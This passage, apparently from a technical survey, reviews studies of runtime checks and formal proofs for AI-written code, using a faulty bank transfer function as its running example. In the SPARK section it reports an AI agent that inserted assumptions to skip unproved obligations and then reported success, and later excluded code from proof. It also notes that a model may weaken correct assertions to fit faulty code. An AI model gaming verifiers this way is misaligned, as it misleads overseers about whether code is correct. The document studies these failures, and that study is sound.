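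But a team monitoring a few invariants of its own would check far fewer rules than the 73 or 160 in the large studies. Stratan, Mandrioli and Bianculli (2025), in *Diagnosing Violations of State-based Specifications in iCFTL*, tested 112 specifications about programs' own variables in ten projects. A typical one might require the variable `temp` to stay below 10 throughout a function. To explain violations, they added instrumentation that records how such a variable got its value, which increased running time by less than 30%.

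Ten projects are too few to show how widely the slowdown varies, but the result suggests that a median slowdown of 6 or 8 is a poor estimate for a handful of invariants in one part of a program. The slowdown could also be much higher, because some monitors do more work as the program's data grows. A monitor that adds up every balance at each transfer gets slower with every new account, whereas the automata for library rules do about the same amount of work at each event however much data the program holds.

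## What runtime checks catch in AI-written code

The large studies of Python and Java projects monitored programs written mostly by people. Studies of AI models and runtime checks often mix two other situations, one in which a model writes the program and a monitor looks for its mistakes, and one in which people write the program and a model writes the checks. Of the five experiments in this section, only one monitors a program written by a model. In the other four, a model writes checks for human-written programs, so they are a guide to AI-written code only if models make the same kinds of mistakes as people.

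### When one model writes both the code and the check

A team can also ask one model for both. Suppose the model that wrote `transfer` adds this check at the end:

```
assert bal[dst] == y + amt
```

The assertion passes even when an account pays itself, because the model missed that case in both the code and the assertion. A monitor that checks only this assertion would not report the fault, even if customers were making money from it. A static verifier wouldn't catch it either, because the assertion only repeats the statement above it and can be proved for every call. The rule that the sum of all balances never changes does catch the fault, because it doesn't depend on how the function calculates each balance.

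Runtime checks catch fewer faults when the model makes the same mistake in the code and in the check. Suppose a model overlooks a special case in 10% of the functions it writes and in 10% of the checks. If the two errors are independent, a fault gets past its check in 1% of functions. If the same misreading always causes both, that rises to 10%, and the checks catch none of these faults.

In *Code-Augur*, Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) argue that a model asked to validate a judgement tends to overlook the same unusual cases that led to the judgement. They don't measure how often this happens. The experiments below differ in how they try to keep the check independent of the code.

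### Three measures of coverage

"Coverage" can mean at least three things here. *Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that ran. *Clause coverage* is the share of the specification's clauses that the monitor evaluated. *Mutation coverage* is the share of planted faults that the checks caught. Each fault is a small change to the program, and the changed program is called a *mutant*.

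Take a single test of the faulty `transfer` that sends 30 from A, which holds 100, to B, which holds 50. All four statements run. The monitor evaluates the precondition and both invariants, and all three hold. To measure mutation coverage, a tool could make these five changes, one at a time:

| Change to `transfer` | Sum after the call | Do the checks catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Third statement adds `amt` instead of subtracting it | 210 | yes |
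| Fourth statement subtracts `amt` instead of adding it | 90 | yes |
| Second statement reads `bal[src]` instead of `bal[dst]` | 200 | yes |
| Fourth statement is missing | 120 | yes |
| The function returns at once | 150 | no |

Mutation coverage is therefore 80%. A postcondition requiring the paying account to lose exactly `amt` would also catch the fifth mutant. All three measures would then be at 100% and every check would pass on the original program, but an account could still create money by paying itself.

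Mutation coverage is still the most informative of the three, because a check such as `assert True` adds to clause coverage but never catches a mutant. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou et al., 2026) cites earlier research that found a strong correlation between catching mutants and catching real errors. However, a mutant usually alters something already in the program, while the fault in `transfer` is a case the model left out. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, and these "equivalent" mutants make coverage look lower than it is.

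### Turning tests into monitors

FlyCatcher uses an AI model to turn existing tests of Java programs into runtime monitors. A test for the bank might send 30 from A to B and assert that B then holds 80. That assertion would be useless in production, where accounts and amounts vary, so the model has to infer a general rule about transfers from the test.

The resulting checker keeps its own record of what the program's data should be, which Souza and colleagues call a shadow state. One of their examples starts from a test of ZooKeeper, a system that coordinates distributed programs. The test adds a child to a node, removes it and checks that the node has no children. The checker generalises this by updating its set of children at every addition or removal and comparing it with the set that ZooKeeper returns. It would catch a fault that ZooKeeper's own test suite misses, in which ZooKeeper always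 returns an empty set.

When the model writes the checker, FlyCatcher gives it the tests but not the code of the methods under test, so the model can't copy the implementation. This makes the check more independent, unless the same model also wrote the tests, which could then carry its misreading of the intended behavior into the checker.

FlyCatcher then runs each checker alongside other tests and sends any errors back to the model for correction. From 400 tests of four systems, Claude Sonnet 4 produced 48 acceptable checkers without feedback, 190 with feedback from static checks such as compilation, and 334 when FlyCatcher also ran tests. Of those 334, 300 passed their system's entire test suite. T2C, an earlier tool that doesn't use a language model, produced 88. The paper gives the improvement as 2.6 times, which matches the 231 checkers that FlyCatcher produced with GPT-4o, but the 300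 from Claude Sonnet 4 is 3.4 times T2C's total.

Souza and colleagues created mutants of ZooKeeper to find out what the checkers catch. The tests reached 3,366 of them and caught 1,544. Running the same tests with 80 checkers turned on caught another 26 of the remaining 1,822, or 1.4%.

That share is low partly because many of the remaining mutants weren't faults. Of 30 missed mutants that Souza and colleagues inspected, 18 were equivalent to the original program. The tests never triggered the faults in the other 12, so better checkers wouldn't have caught them without better inputs. If the same proportions hold for all the missed mutants, the checkers caught 3% to 4% of the real faults that the tests had missed.

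T2C's checkers caught 5 of the 26, so Souza and colleagues conclude that FlyCatcher detects 5.2 times as many errors. But they ran T2C only on mutants that FlyCatcher had already caught, because T2C needs manual configuration for each run. The comparison therefore leaves out any mutants that only T2C would have caught.

False alarms were rare. Under simulated workloads with network failures, 169 of 5.5 million checks failed in ZooKeeper, and none of 37,600 failed in the database Cassandra. Fewer than half of the checkers ran in these experiments, so there is little evidence about the rest. The checkers added 2.7% to the running time of the relevant tests in ZooKeeper, 17.3% in Cassandra and 40.3% in HBase, another database.

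### Keeping the invariants that survive the tests

*Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg, 2026) presents Oca, which starts from the program instead of the tests. Oca shows a model each method of a Java program and asks for up to five invariants at the method's start and up to five at its end. It then inserts these invariants into the program, runs the existing tests, and keeps those that ran at least once and never failed.

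Daikon, an older tool, works similarly but builds its invariants from fixed templates. A model can write any Java condition, and on average 28% of Oca's surviving invariants call one of the project's own methods, which Daikon's templates can't do.

This freedom also makes the checks riskier, because a condition that calls a method may change the program's data or never finish. Oca turns off checks that hang. If a test that used to pass now fails, Oca searches for the check responsible and turns it off too. A check that changes data without making any test fail stays in the program.

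Suppose Oca runs on the faulty `transfer` with tests that only move money between different accounts. Two plausible invariants would survive:

- The sum of all balances is the same as before the call.
- The paying account's balance has fallen by `amt`.

The first self-transfer of 30 violates both invariants and reveals the fault. But after the programmer fixes the function, the invariant about the paying account raises a false alarm at every self-transfer, because the balance correctly stays at 100 instead of falling to 70. That invariant never held for all transfers, but the tests didn't include a counterexample.

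In a study by Arvan and colleagues, two reviewers examined 50 surviving invariants from each tool without knowing which tool had produced them, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 9 of Oca's 50 invariants (18%) and 38 of Daikon's 50 (76%) were not true in general.

Filtering by tests also has a drawback for new code. If one of the bank's tests makes a self-transfer but doesn't check the result, Oca detects that the sum changed and discards the invariant that would have exposed the fault. FlyCatcher similarly rejects any checker that fails while the current program runs its tests. Both tools rely on the program being mostly right already, which is reasonable for mature Java systems but less so for code that a model has just written.

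Arvan and colleagues also tested the invariants on 25 real bugs from five Java projects. They first inferred invariants from each buggy program, leaving out the tests that reveal the bug. They then ran those tests and counted the bug as exposed if at least one invariant failed but held throughout the tests of the repaired program. Oca exposed nine bugs and Daikon exposed four.

One of the nine bugs was in a method that adds up squared errors. Mathematically, the result can't be negative, but a rounding error produced about −7 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. Both tools had inferred that the result should be at least zero, so both exposed the bug.

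Most of the overall difference between the tools comes from one project, Collections, where Oca exposed all five bugs and Daikon only one. On the other 20 bugs, Oca exposed four and Daikon three. The experiment supplied the inputs that trigger each bug, so Oca's 36% is the share of bugs that its invariants expose once the right input arrives. In daily use, a monitor might run for a long time before it receives that input.

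### Assertions between the statements

FlyCatcher and Oca check a method when it starts or returns. Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, study assertions inside a function, at points they call checkpoints. In one example, a function that merges overlapping intervals should first sort them by start point, but a faulty version sorts them by end point. Given [10, 20] and [1, 100], it returns [10, 100] instead of [1, 100]. An assertion right after the sort fails at the faulty step, which makes the fault easier to locate.

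They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, to add such assertions to correct solutions of 150 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They ran the assertions on the correct programs and on mutants. They also trained each model to write better assertions, using a method called SpecCoder. The table shows average scores. "Valid" is the share of assertions that could run safely. "Correct" is the share of test runs in which an assertion held every time it was reached, counting only runs that reached it. "Mutants caught" counts only mutants that can reach the assertion and whose fault comes before it.

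| Model (billions of parameters) | Valid | Correct | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, prompted | 83% | 28% | 17% |
| 7, trained | 90% | 44% | 78% |
| 14, prompted | 79% | 52% | 20% |
| 14, trained | 100% | 65% | 77% |
| 32, prompted | 90% | 63% | 26% |
| 32, trained | 99.7% | 81% | 68% |

The prompted models often wrote assertions that couldn't run, failed on correct programs or were trivial. For the interval program, a typical trivial assertion would require the number of intervals to be at least zero. An assertion that no intervals overlap would fail on a correct program if it ran before the function had merged them. On average, only 39% of the prompted models' assertions caught any mutant.

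For training, a teacher model wrote assertions and revised them after seeing how they performed on a correct program and its mutants. SpecCoder accepted an annotated program only if every assertion held on the correct version and caught at least 90% of the relevant mutants. The training raised mutation coverage far more than correctness. Even the best trained model's assertions scored only 81% for correctness, so a monitor that used them unfiltered would raise many false alarms.

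Training and evaluation both used mutants, which may favour the trained models. The benefit was much smaller on human-made bugs. When Le-Anh and colleagues used the assertions to help the 32-billion-parameter model repair such bugs, its first-attempt success rate rose from 26.1% to 28.3%.

Qwen2.5-Coder dates from 2024, and newer models probably write better assertions than these percentages suggest. The result still shows why a team should run a model's assertions on both correct and faulty programs before relying on them. If the team ran them only on correct programs, every trivial assertion would pass.

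### Searching for inputs that break the assertions

An assertion can catch a fault only if some input triggers it. Code-Augur therefore combines model-written assertions with a *fuzzer*, a tool that generates many inputs and keeps varying the ones that produce new behaviour. When the model classifies code as secure, it must add an assertion to the source code stating the assumption behind that classification. The fuzzer then searches for inputs that violate the assertion.

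Luo and colleagues illustrate this with Little CMS, a library that converts colours. A pixel format and a colour space must have the same number of channels. One function appears to enforce this, but it accepts a "wildcard" format without comparing the numbers. A crafted file can therefore combine a 13-channel format with a one-channel colour space. Nothing visible happens until much later, when the library tries to read 13 channels from four bytes of memory.

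The assertion that the two numbers are equal fails as soon as they differ. The fuzzer can trigger this failure more easily than the later memory error, which would require the input to get through several more steps. For some numerical assertions, the fuzzer also receives a measure of how close each input came to breaking the condition.

The fuzzer searches for inputs without relying on the model's reading of the code. But when an assertion fails, the model still decides whether the program or the assertion is wrong, and it may weaken a correct assertion to fit faulty code. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a commentary on Code-Augur, adds that if a model misunderstands a component, it will write the misunderstanding into the repository as an invariant.

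Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and Atlantis, the system that won a US government competition for finding vulnerabilities automatically. They used 63 known vulnerabilities in open-source programs and counted any other bugs the tools found. Each tool had up to four hours and $100 of model use per task. The table combines the results from both benchmarks for the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Atlantis failed to run on two programs, which lowered its total.

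| Tool | Known vulnerabilities found | Other bugs found | Average cost of an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur | 41 of 63 | 76 | $45.41 |
| Claude Code | 42 of 63 | 38 | $16.04 |
| Atlantis | 34 of 61 | 31 | $73.90 |

Code-Augur was no better than Claude Code at finding the known vulnerabilities. Its whole advantage came from the 76 other bugs, 37 of which were in four versions of gpsd, a program that reads data from GPS receivers. Luo and colleagues told bugs apart by where the program crashed, so one underlying mistake could count several times. Code-Augur also cost almost three times as much per audit as Claude Code.

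Of the 117 bugs in Code-Augur's row, the fuzzer found 45 by violating an assertion and 18 through ordinary crashes. The model found the other 54 by reading the code. Luo and colleagues didn't run Code-Augur without its assertions, so it might have found some of the 45 anyway.

An assertion can also stay useful after the first bug report. In gpsd, Code-Augur recorded that the number of visible satellites must not exceed 184, the size of the array that stores them. More than ten of the program's drivers copied this number directly from incoming data. The developers' first fix limited one loop that used the number, but the number could still exceed 184, so the assertion would still have failed. After further fixes over four months, the developers raised the limit to 230 because one type of receiver could legitimately report that many satellites. The original invariant had therefore been too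 strict, but it revealed a real problem with the array.

Outside the benchmarks, Code-Augur found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven open-source projects, and developers have confirmed or fixed 16 of them. This is good evidence that the method finds real faults in software that people wrote and tested for years, but it doesn't show what share of the faults remains.

### Monitoring a program that a model wrote

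The experiment that does monitor AI-written code is *Vibe-Coding* by Töpfer, Plášil and colleagues (2026). It examines whether people who can't program could get working software from a model without anyone reading the code. The model, GPT-5 nano, wrote a program that controls villagers in a made-up game. At each step the program assigns every villager a task, such as farming or fighting, and the village must defeat a dragon within 30 steps.

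The monitor checks two kinds of rules. Generic rules cover the program's form, such as requiring that every villager has exactly one task. Functional rules describe the strategy a game expert wants, such as requiring that the villagers attack at least once in the first 15 steps. When the program breaks a rule, the model receives a short report, such as "no attack in steps 1–15", and revises the program.

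Töpfer and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback. They ran ten attempts with each and allowed up to ten unsuccessful revisions per attempt. When the model received reports on both kinds of rules, it usually produced an acceptable program within a few rounds. Reports on the generic rules alone worked less well. When the model received only the outcome of the game, such as a loss and the dragon's remaining strength, it often made no progress.

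Part of this advantage is expected, because the full reports name the rules the program must satisfy. But it also shows that a monitor's full report can help a model correct its own code much more than the word "failed" alone. The people who wanted the program supplied the rules, so the model couldn't repeat its own misreading in the checks.

Töpfer and colleagues present their experiment, which covers one invented game, as a feasibility study. They ran each accepted program from several starting positions but didn't count the faults that the monitor missed. A program could pass every check and still do something foolish that no rule forbids.

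### Two generated programs that check each other

A 2025 proposal called "correct-ish by design" uses a second program in place of handwritten invariants. In it, two Python programs generated from NASA's specification of SAFER monitor each other at runtime. SAFER is a small jet backpack that lets an astronaut who has drifted away fly back to the spacecraft.

The proposal favours continuous monitoring over proof before deployment. This has some appeal when models write the code, because a proof covers one version of a program and a model can replace that version within minutes. The monitor keeps checking whatever version is running. If the specification allows only one answer and two programs give different answers, at least one of them must be wrong.

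Agreement between the two programs proves much less than disagreement, because two models could each write `transfer` with the same fault, and the monitor would find no disagreement after a self-transfer. An error in the specification would also end up in both programs. Using different models or programming languages might make shared errors less common, but someone would have to measure by how much.

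When the programs disagree, the monitor can't determine which one is right. A bank could hold the payment until someone investigates, but the controller of a jet backpack has to choose an action immediately, so it also needs a safe default.

VibeContract, another proposal, would attach contracts to the tasks a developer gives a model. It has no experimental results on how many faults those contracts would catch.

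### Comparing the methods on the same programs

The detection rates in this section can't be ranked against each other. FlyCatcher's 1.4% refers to mutants that the existing tests had missed, Oca's 36% refers to real bugs with the triggering inputs supplied, and SpecCoder's 68% to 78% refers to mutants that could affect a particular assertion. These experiments can show whether a method catches certain faults on certain inputs, and in some cases whether it does better than one earlier tool.

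A fairer comparison would start with programs that several current models wrote for the same tasks, including the mistakes they actually made. Researchers could then check every program in the following ways, with the same inputs and the same budget:

- tests alone
- invariants written by people
- invariants written by the model that wrote the program
- invariants written by a different model that sees only the requirements
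- each set of invariants combined with a fuzzer
- an attempt to prove the same invariants

For each method, experiments would need to report the faults caught, the false alarms, the slowdown and the hours people spent. Comparing invariants from the model that wrote the code with invariants from a different model would also show how often a model's code and checks share an error. None of the five experiments makes that comparison.

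## What proofs of AI-written code catch and miss

The runtime checks in the previous section could catch a fault only after a test, fuzzer or user supplied the input that triggers it. A static verifier doesn't need that input, but it can only check the code against the conditions somebody wrote, which may be wrong or incomplete.

### Three faults that running checks had missed

Falda (2026), in *Federated Formal Verification*, describes a verification project on Mercury, a trading platform at the company Bullish. Mercury runs in a Java virtual machine but calls some native libraries. A tool called CBMC found three faults in them:

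- The memory allocator for JSON data did arithmetic on unsigned integers that could wrap around from the largest value to a small one.
- The HTTP parser counted the bytes it had processed in a way for which the C standard defines no result.
- The code for changing JSON data broke the contract of its memory allocator's interface.

Valgrind, AddressSanitizer and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer had reported none of these faults. All three are runtime monitors that check for memory errors or operations that C leaves undefined. Fuzzing with the libraries' own input collections had also missed the faults.

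CBMC is a *bounded model checker*. It copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times, called the bound, and turns the resulting loop-free program into a logical formula. A solver then searches for input values that make a check fail, and CBMC reports any it finds to the developer. If none exist, no execution within the bound breaks a check.

Suppose the bank processes a list of transfers in a loop and the bound is three. The checker covers every list of up to three transfers, with every combination of accounts and amounts, so it would find the self-transfer. It would miss a fault that needs a fourth transfer, such as a write past the end of an array with room for three. CBMC can also check whether the loop could run more times than the bound allows. If the loop can't, the result holds for all executions.

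Such a search can find faults that runtime checks miss. For example, a hypothetical allocator has 1,000 bytes, has already handed out 100, and grants a request when `used + size <= 1000`. With 32-bit unsigned integers, a request for 4,294,967,200 bytes brings the sum to 4,294,967,300, which wraps around to 4, so the allocator grants it. Only 100 of the 4.3 billion possible sizes trigger this fault. A fuzzer could easily miss them all, but a solver works them out from the condition. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer also doesn't report unsigned wraparound by default, because C defines this behavior.

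Falda works at Bullish, so this is a company's account of its own system. The project used AI agents to search for proofs, so the three faults show what a proof tool can find in ordinary library code, but not how often AI-written code has such faults.

A runtime check, not a proof, caught the most dramatic fault in the same project. Mercury charges traders a periodic funding fee, and the code that applied the fee left out a conversion between two number scales. If events had occurred in certain orders, traders would have paid 10<sup>12</sup> times too much. The check was an assertion generated from a formal specification, and it failed when a unit test ran on real data. The fault lay between the component that represents the funding rate and the code that used its result.

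### Proved fixes for real bug reports

In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model can fix a real bug and prove the fix correct. They started with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests that a correct fix must pass. They added a formal specification, a fixed implementation and a proof to each issue.

One of the issues is that matplotlib, a plotting library, cut off part of some histograms. The specification requires the plot's bounds to enclose every point and to touch the outermost point on each side. Proving all of matplotlib correct would be impractical, so the proof covers only the new or changed code. For each unchanged function that this code calls, the proof relies on an axiom, an assumption about what the function does. The fixed implementation must pass the verifier and the old one must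 fail, which shows that the specification rules out the reported bug.

Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 with three proof tools. The model wrote one version of each change for the verifier and another as a Python patch. Only the first version was verified, and three AI auditors judged whether the two made the same change. The table gives the range across the tools as a share of all 500 issues, and its two columns of results come from separate runs.

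| What the model received | Patch passes the hidden tests | Patch passes the tests and has a matching proof |
|---|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% | not measured |
| The issue and a verifier; the model writes the specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| The issue, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |

With a correct specification, requiring a proof lowered the success rate by only 0.9 points on average. The specification itself raised the success rate by about ten points, partly because it showed which functions to change. When the model was told only which functions to change, it fixed 88.2% of the issues.

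The original tests missed many faults. When an AI auditor wrote extra tests for the patches in the first row, the success rate fell from 85.0% to 58.2%, which means about 32% of the patches that had passed now failed. The auditor found these failures by testing, not by proof. A test counted against a patch if the known correct fix passed it and the model's patch did not, so some failures may be harmless differences on inputs that the issue never mentioned.

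The proofs in the second row are weaker than their success rate suggests, because the model chose what to prove. In a separate experiment, only about 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. The most common problem, in 42.5% of them, was that the specification covered too little of the required behaviour. About half of even the specifications that accompanied a successful patch failed the audit. The auditors were also AI models, so Ma and colleagues treat their verdicts as evidence, not proof.

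### Every condition proved, and the encoding still wrong

Code can still go wrong outside the proved conditions, as a cryptographic project shows. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write security software in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada that comes with a verifier called GNATprove. The agents wrote nearly all of the 77,700 lines of code. GNATprove turned the code and its contracts into 49,280 proof obligations, which are individual conditions such as "this index lies inside the array". All of them now have proofs.

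GNATprove proved that a few components, such as the SHA hash functions and AES encryption, compute the specified function. For most others, it proved only that the code never overflows, reads outside an array or uses uninitialised data.

FrodoKEM, a key-exchange scheme designed to resist quantum computers, belongs to the second group. One of its routines packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's version always put two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest of the scheme's parameter sets. Every obligation had a proof, and the code passed the tests for the smallest set. Known-answer tests for the larger sets, which compare the program's output with published results, revealed the fault. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification, but no proved condition specified how many bits belong in each number.

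The second fault was in the agent's code for SSH, the protocol for secure remote login. The two sides compute encryption keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. The connection appeared to start normally because the opening steps don't use those keys, but the first encrypted packet failed against OpenSSH, an independent implementation. If both sides had run the agent's code, they would have computed the same wrong keys and the exchange would have worked.

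A proof that code computes the right result can also miss timing leaks, where the code's running time depends on a secret and can reveal it. Philipp therefore used the testing tools TIMECOP and dudect to look for them. The absence of such leaks is a hyperproperty, like the bank's rule about hidden balances, so a contract for a single call can't express it.

The agent also tried to get around the verifier. When it couldn't prove some obligations, it added statements telling GNATprove to assume them and reported success. In the bank's `transfer`, an agent could similarly add an assumption that `src` and `dst` differ. The verifier would accept the function, but self-transfers would still create money. After Philipp forbade such assumptions, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. Banning all exclusions wasn't possible because code for network connections needs them, so a person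 had to review each one.

Two true obligations were too hard for the automatic solvers, so the agent proved them in Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step. As with the random programs that Boogie rejected, the solvers' failure didn't mean that the code was wrong.

### Accepted proofs that establish little

In Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *VERIFIED BUT VACUOUS*, the question is what it means when a paper reports that a verifier accepted a certain percentage of AI-written programs. They distinguish three points at which verified code generation can fail:

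- The verifier rejects the program.
- The verifier accepts the program, but the program's postconditions never refer to the specification of the task.
- The postconditions refer to the specification, but the specification doesn't express what the user wanted.

Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. A function with no postcondition fails at the second point, because the verifier has nothing to prove about its result. Suppose instead that the specification accepts any number that is at least zero, like the earlier weak contract for absolute values. A function whose postcondition refers to that specification can always return 0 and still pass verification, so it fails at the third point.

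To measure the second kind of failure, Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7. The model wrote programs in Dafny, and a compiler translated them into Python. The last two rows of the table give shares of the accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
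| Has any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Has a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The original method's example prompt contains no postcondition, and the model followed that pattern. The prompt lists expected results in `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during the proof and checks only when the program runs. So for most of these programs, Dafny proved properties such as termination but not that the answer was right. The last row probably understates the number of useful proofs, because a postcondition written directly into the function can be meaningful without naming anything in the specification.

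The third kind of failure appeared in VCG, the team's own system. VCG rejects any component whose postconditions don't refer to its specification. Even so, 124 of 1,080 fully verified Rust programs (11.5%) failed hidden tests on one benchmark, and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed on another. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust or in the tests.

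The 1,316 programs that passed on the second benchmark provide more direct evidence. Vempaty and colleagues checked their preconditions and ran their postconditions as code on right and wrong answers. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed both checks, so most had a problem in their contract even though they passed their tests. A runtime monitor also runs postconditions as code, but to check the program rather than the contract.

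### Half of a benchmark's specifications were flawed

People write faulty specifications too. CLEVER is a benchmark of 161 small programming tasks for Lean, each with a human-written specification. In *ISOMORPHISM IS NOT ENOUGH*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three AI models attempt the tasks and produce an argument for any suspected error in a specification. The audit found 80 flawed specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

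| Model | Programs proved | Against sound specifications | Against flawed specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 104 | 70 | 34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 105 | 72 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77 | 53 | 24 |

Nearly a third of each model's proofs therefore showed only that a program met a flawed specification. Lean accepted them because they were valid for the specification as written.

Of the 80 flawed specifications, 48 expressed the condition incorrectly in Lean. In 15 tasks, the author wrote "and" instead of "if … then". For the bank, the intended rule might be "if the account holds at least `amt`, then the money moves". With "and", the rule becomes "the account holds at least `amt`, and the money moves". No function can satisfy this when a customer with 100 asks to send 500. Another 21 specifications were based on a misreading of the task description.

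A rule that is too weak is harder to notice than one that no program can satisfy, which people tend to discover when a proof fails and they look for the reason. The models proved programs against flawed specifications more often when the flaw weakened the condition.

Writing and proving programs exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. Sosso and colleagues found most of the flaws by having each model write its own specification from the task description and try to prove it equivalent to CLEVER's. When the proof failed, the model had to explain where the two differed. Some differences were not errors, because 13 task descriptions allowed more than one reasonable reading. The comparison can also miss a flaw, because two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent.

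### Correct programs that run too long

A program can meet a sound specification and still be unusable. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) tested this on 250 programming contest problems they had translated into Dafny. Their system lets a model revise its program and proof up to 20 times in response to the verifier's error messages. It produced verified programs for 56.4% of the problems, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 with a single attempt.

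Breen and colleagues then compiled the 127 verified programs for the easy and medium problems to Python and ran the contests' original tests. Of these programs, 38 passed, 83 exceeded the time limit, six exceeded the memory limit, and none gave a wrong answer.

The specifications set no limit on time or memory, so the model could use a slow method that was easier to prove correct. For example, a version of `transfer` could compare every account with every other account before moving the money. It would meet the bank's contract, but with a million accounts it would make about 500 billion comparisons per transfer.

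Part of the delay comes from the translation, because Dafny's sets and maps run more slowly in Python than Python's built-in ones, so the 83 failures don't all mean that the model chose a poor method. Static analysis of the kind used for Ciao, or a monitor with a timer, could catch some of the slow programs.

### What a proof takes on trust

Like the proofs about Copilot monitors, proofs of AI-written code depend on a trusted base. It usually includes four things:

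- **The verifier and its solvers.** A bug can make them accept a false claim.
- **The compiler.** GNATprove reasons about SPARK source code, but the computer runs machine code from a compiler that has no proof of correctness.
- **The runtime library.** A Dafny program compiled to Python relies on Python code for its sets and maps.
- **The environment.** The SPARK programs assume that their source of random numbers and their network connections behave as the contracts state. The fixes in *SWE-PROOF* assume the same of every unchanged function they call.

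The solver can introduce errors. Verus, a verifier for Rust, checks each condition by having the solver z3 search for a counterexample. For `transfer`, z3 would search for accounts and an amount for which the sum changes. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such case exists, Verus treats the condition as proved. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports that z3 sometimes returns "unsatisfiable" when a solution exists. Verus could then accept a function like the faulty `transfer` as verified.

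When a solver reports that a solution exists, anyone can check it by trying the values. A wrong "unsatisfiable" is harder to notice because there are no values to try. One remedy is a *certificate*, a list of reasoning steps that a much smaller program can check. For example, no values of the true-or-false variables x and y satisfy all four of the conditions "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". If x is false, the first condition requires y to be true, so the second fails. If x is true, the third requires y to be true, so the fourth fails. A program can check these steps without any search.

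Philipp extended z3 to write such certificates and had AI agents build checkers for them, with proofs that the checkers never accept a false claim. The checkers confirmed all 3,726 of z3's answers for 20 Rust packages, so none of those results depended on a wrong answer. The same work found errors in three existing certificate checkers, including drat-trim.

People can also misjudge whether two formal statements mean the same thing. In Falda's project, a specification in the language TLA+ included a claim about every pair of logs, with a theorem from the proof tool Coq cited as its proof. The Coq theorem covered only pairs with a common origin. Each statement looked right on its own, but a third tool found a six-step execution that violated the broader claim. The project then added the missing condition to the TLA+ specification.

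A monitor has a trusted base too, but it observes the compiled program. If a compiler error changed a balance, the bank's monitor could detect the wrong sum, whereas a proof about the source code could not.

### What a proof costs

The table puts figures from two proof projects next to those from the large Python study by Shen and colleagues.

| Work | Effort and money | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
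| Philipp: three security modules with proofs | about 16 hours of supervision and €150 for AI models | none from the proofs |
| Falda: proofs of 26 assumptions about a protocol that keeps servers consistent | 17 hours of working time with 20 AI agents | none from the proofs |
| Shen and colleagues: monitoring of library rules in 1,463 projects | about 200 hours to inspect, fix and report violations | median slowdown of about 6 |

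The rows describe different kinds of work, so they don't show which method takes less effort for the same invariant. But they suggest that AI models have greatly reduced the effort some proofs take. Philipp compares six hours of supervision for FrodoKEM with the roughly six weeks a junior developer needed for a similar implementation and proof. The difference is a factor of 40, or about 20 after adding time for review and for writing the agents' instructions. This is only one comparison, and the proof covered only runtime errors.

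Falda estimates that one specialist would have needed five to seven months for the 26 proofs. The team that ran the project also made this estimate, so the estimated saving has no independent check.

If a monitor adds 10% to the cost of a service that takes €1,000 a month to run, it costs €100 a month. The proof's 16 hours of supervision, at €60 an hour, and €150 for AI models come to €1,110, or about eleven months of the monitor's computing cost. The proof compares better if the service is larger, and the monitor does if the code changes often, because each change can require a new proof. Running GNATprove on the whole SPARK collection takes hours even when nobody has to write anything new.

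When a program is large, a team may have to prove much less than it would like. In *A Star is Reborn*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote the engine of the PHP interpreter, which runs many websites, from C into safe Rust, a form of Rust that prevents direct memory errors. Rewriting a large interpreter is expensive even with coding agents, so they chose the old version 5.0.0, whose engine has 37,000 lines.

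Safe Rust alone doesn't prevent every vulnerability. Suppose the interpreter stores its values in numbered slots and frees slot 7 while a variable still refers to it. If it then puts a database password into slot 7, a script that prints the variable will reveal the password. Rust allows this because it is a valid read of an existing slot. At least 56 of the 173 past vulnerabilities that Li and colleagues collected involved unintended access that safe Rust alone would not prevent.

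To rule out such access, they used Verus to prove that operations read and change only permitted values. They kept the work manageable by limiting the proof to a core part of the interpreter and leaving the results of arithmetic and text operations unspecified. Tests provide the evidence for the rest. The new interpreter handled all 173 vulnerabilities safely and gave the same output as the C version on 1,143 tests and eight applications. It ran 15% slower than the C version on average.

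## Combining proofs with runtime checks

A team can use both proofs and monitoring in the same program. It can start with a runtime check for every condition in the contract and then run a static verifier. If the verifier proves that a condition always holds, the check can never fail, so the compiler leaves it out. If the verifier shows that a condition must fail, the developer gets an error before the program runs. Any condition that the verifier can't prove or disprove keeps its check, called a *residual check*.

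If a proof fails, the program can still check the condition at runtime, though the check slows it down. A program with such residual checks isn't verified, because a check may fail while a customer is waiting.

### The checks that `transfer` still needs

Suppose the bank has a million accounts and runs the faulty `transfer` with every check on. The two sums and the scan for negative balances each read the whole table, so the checks read about three million balances per call.

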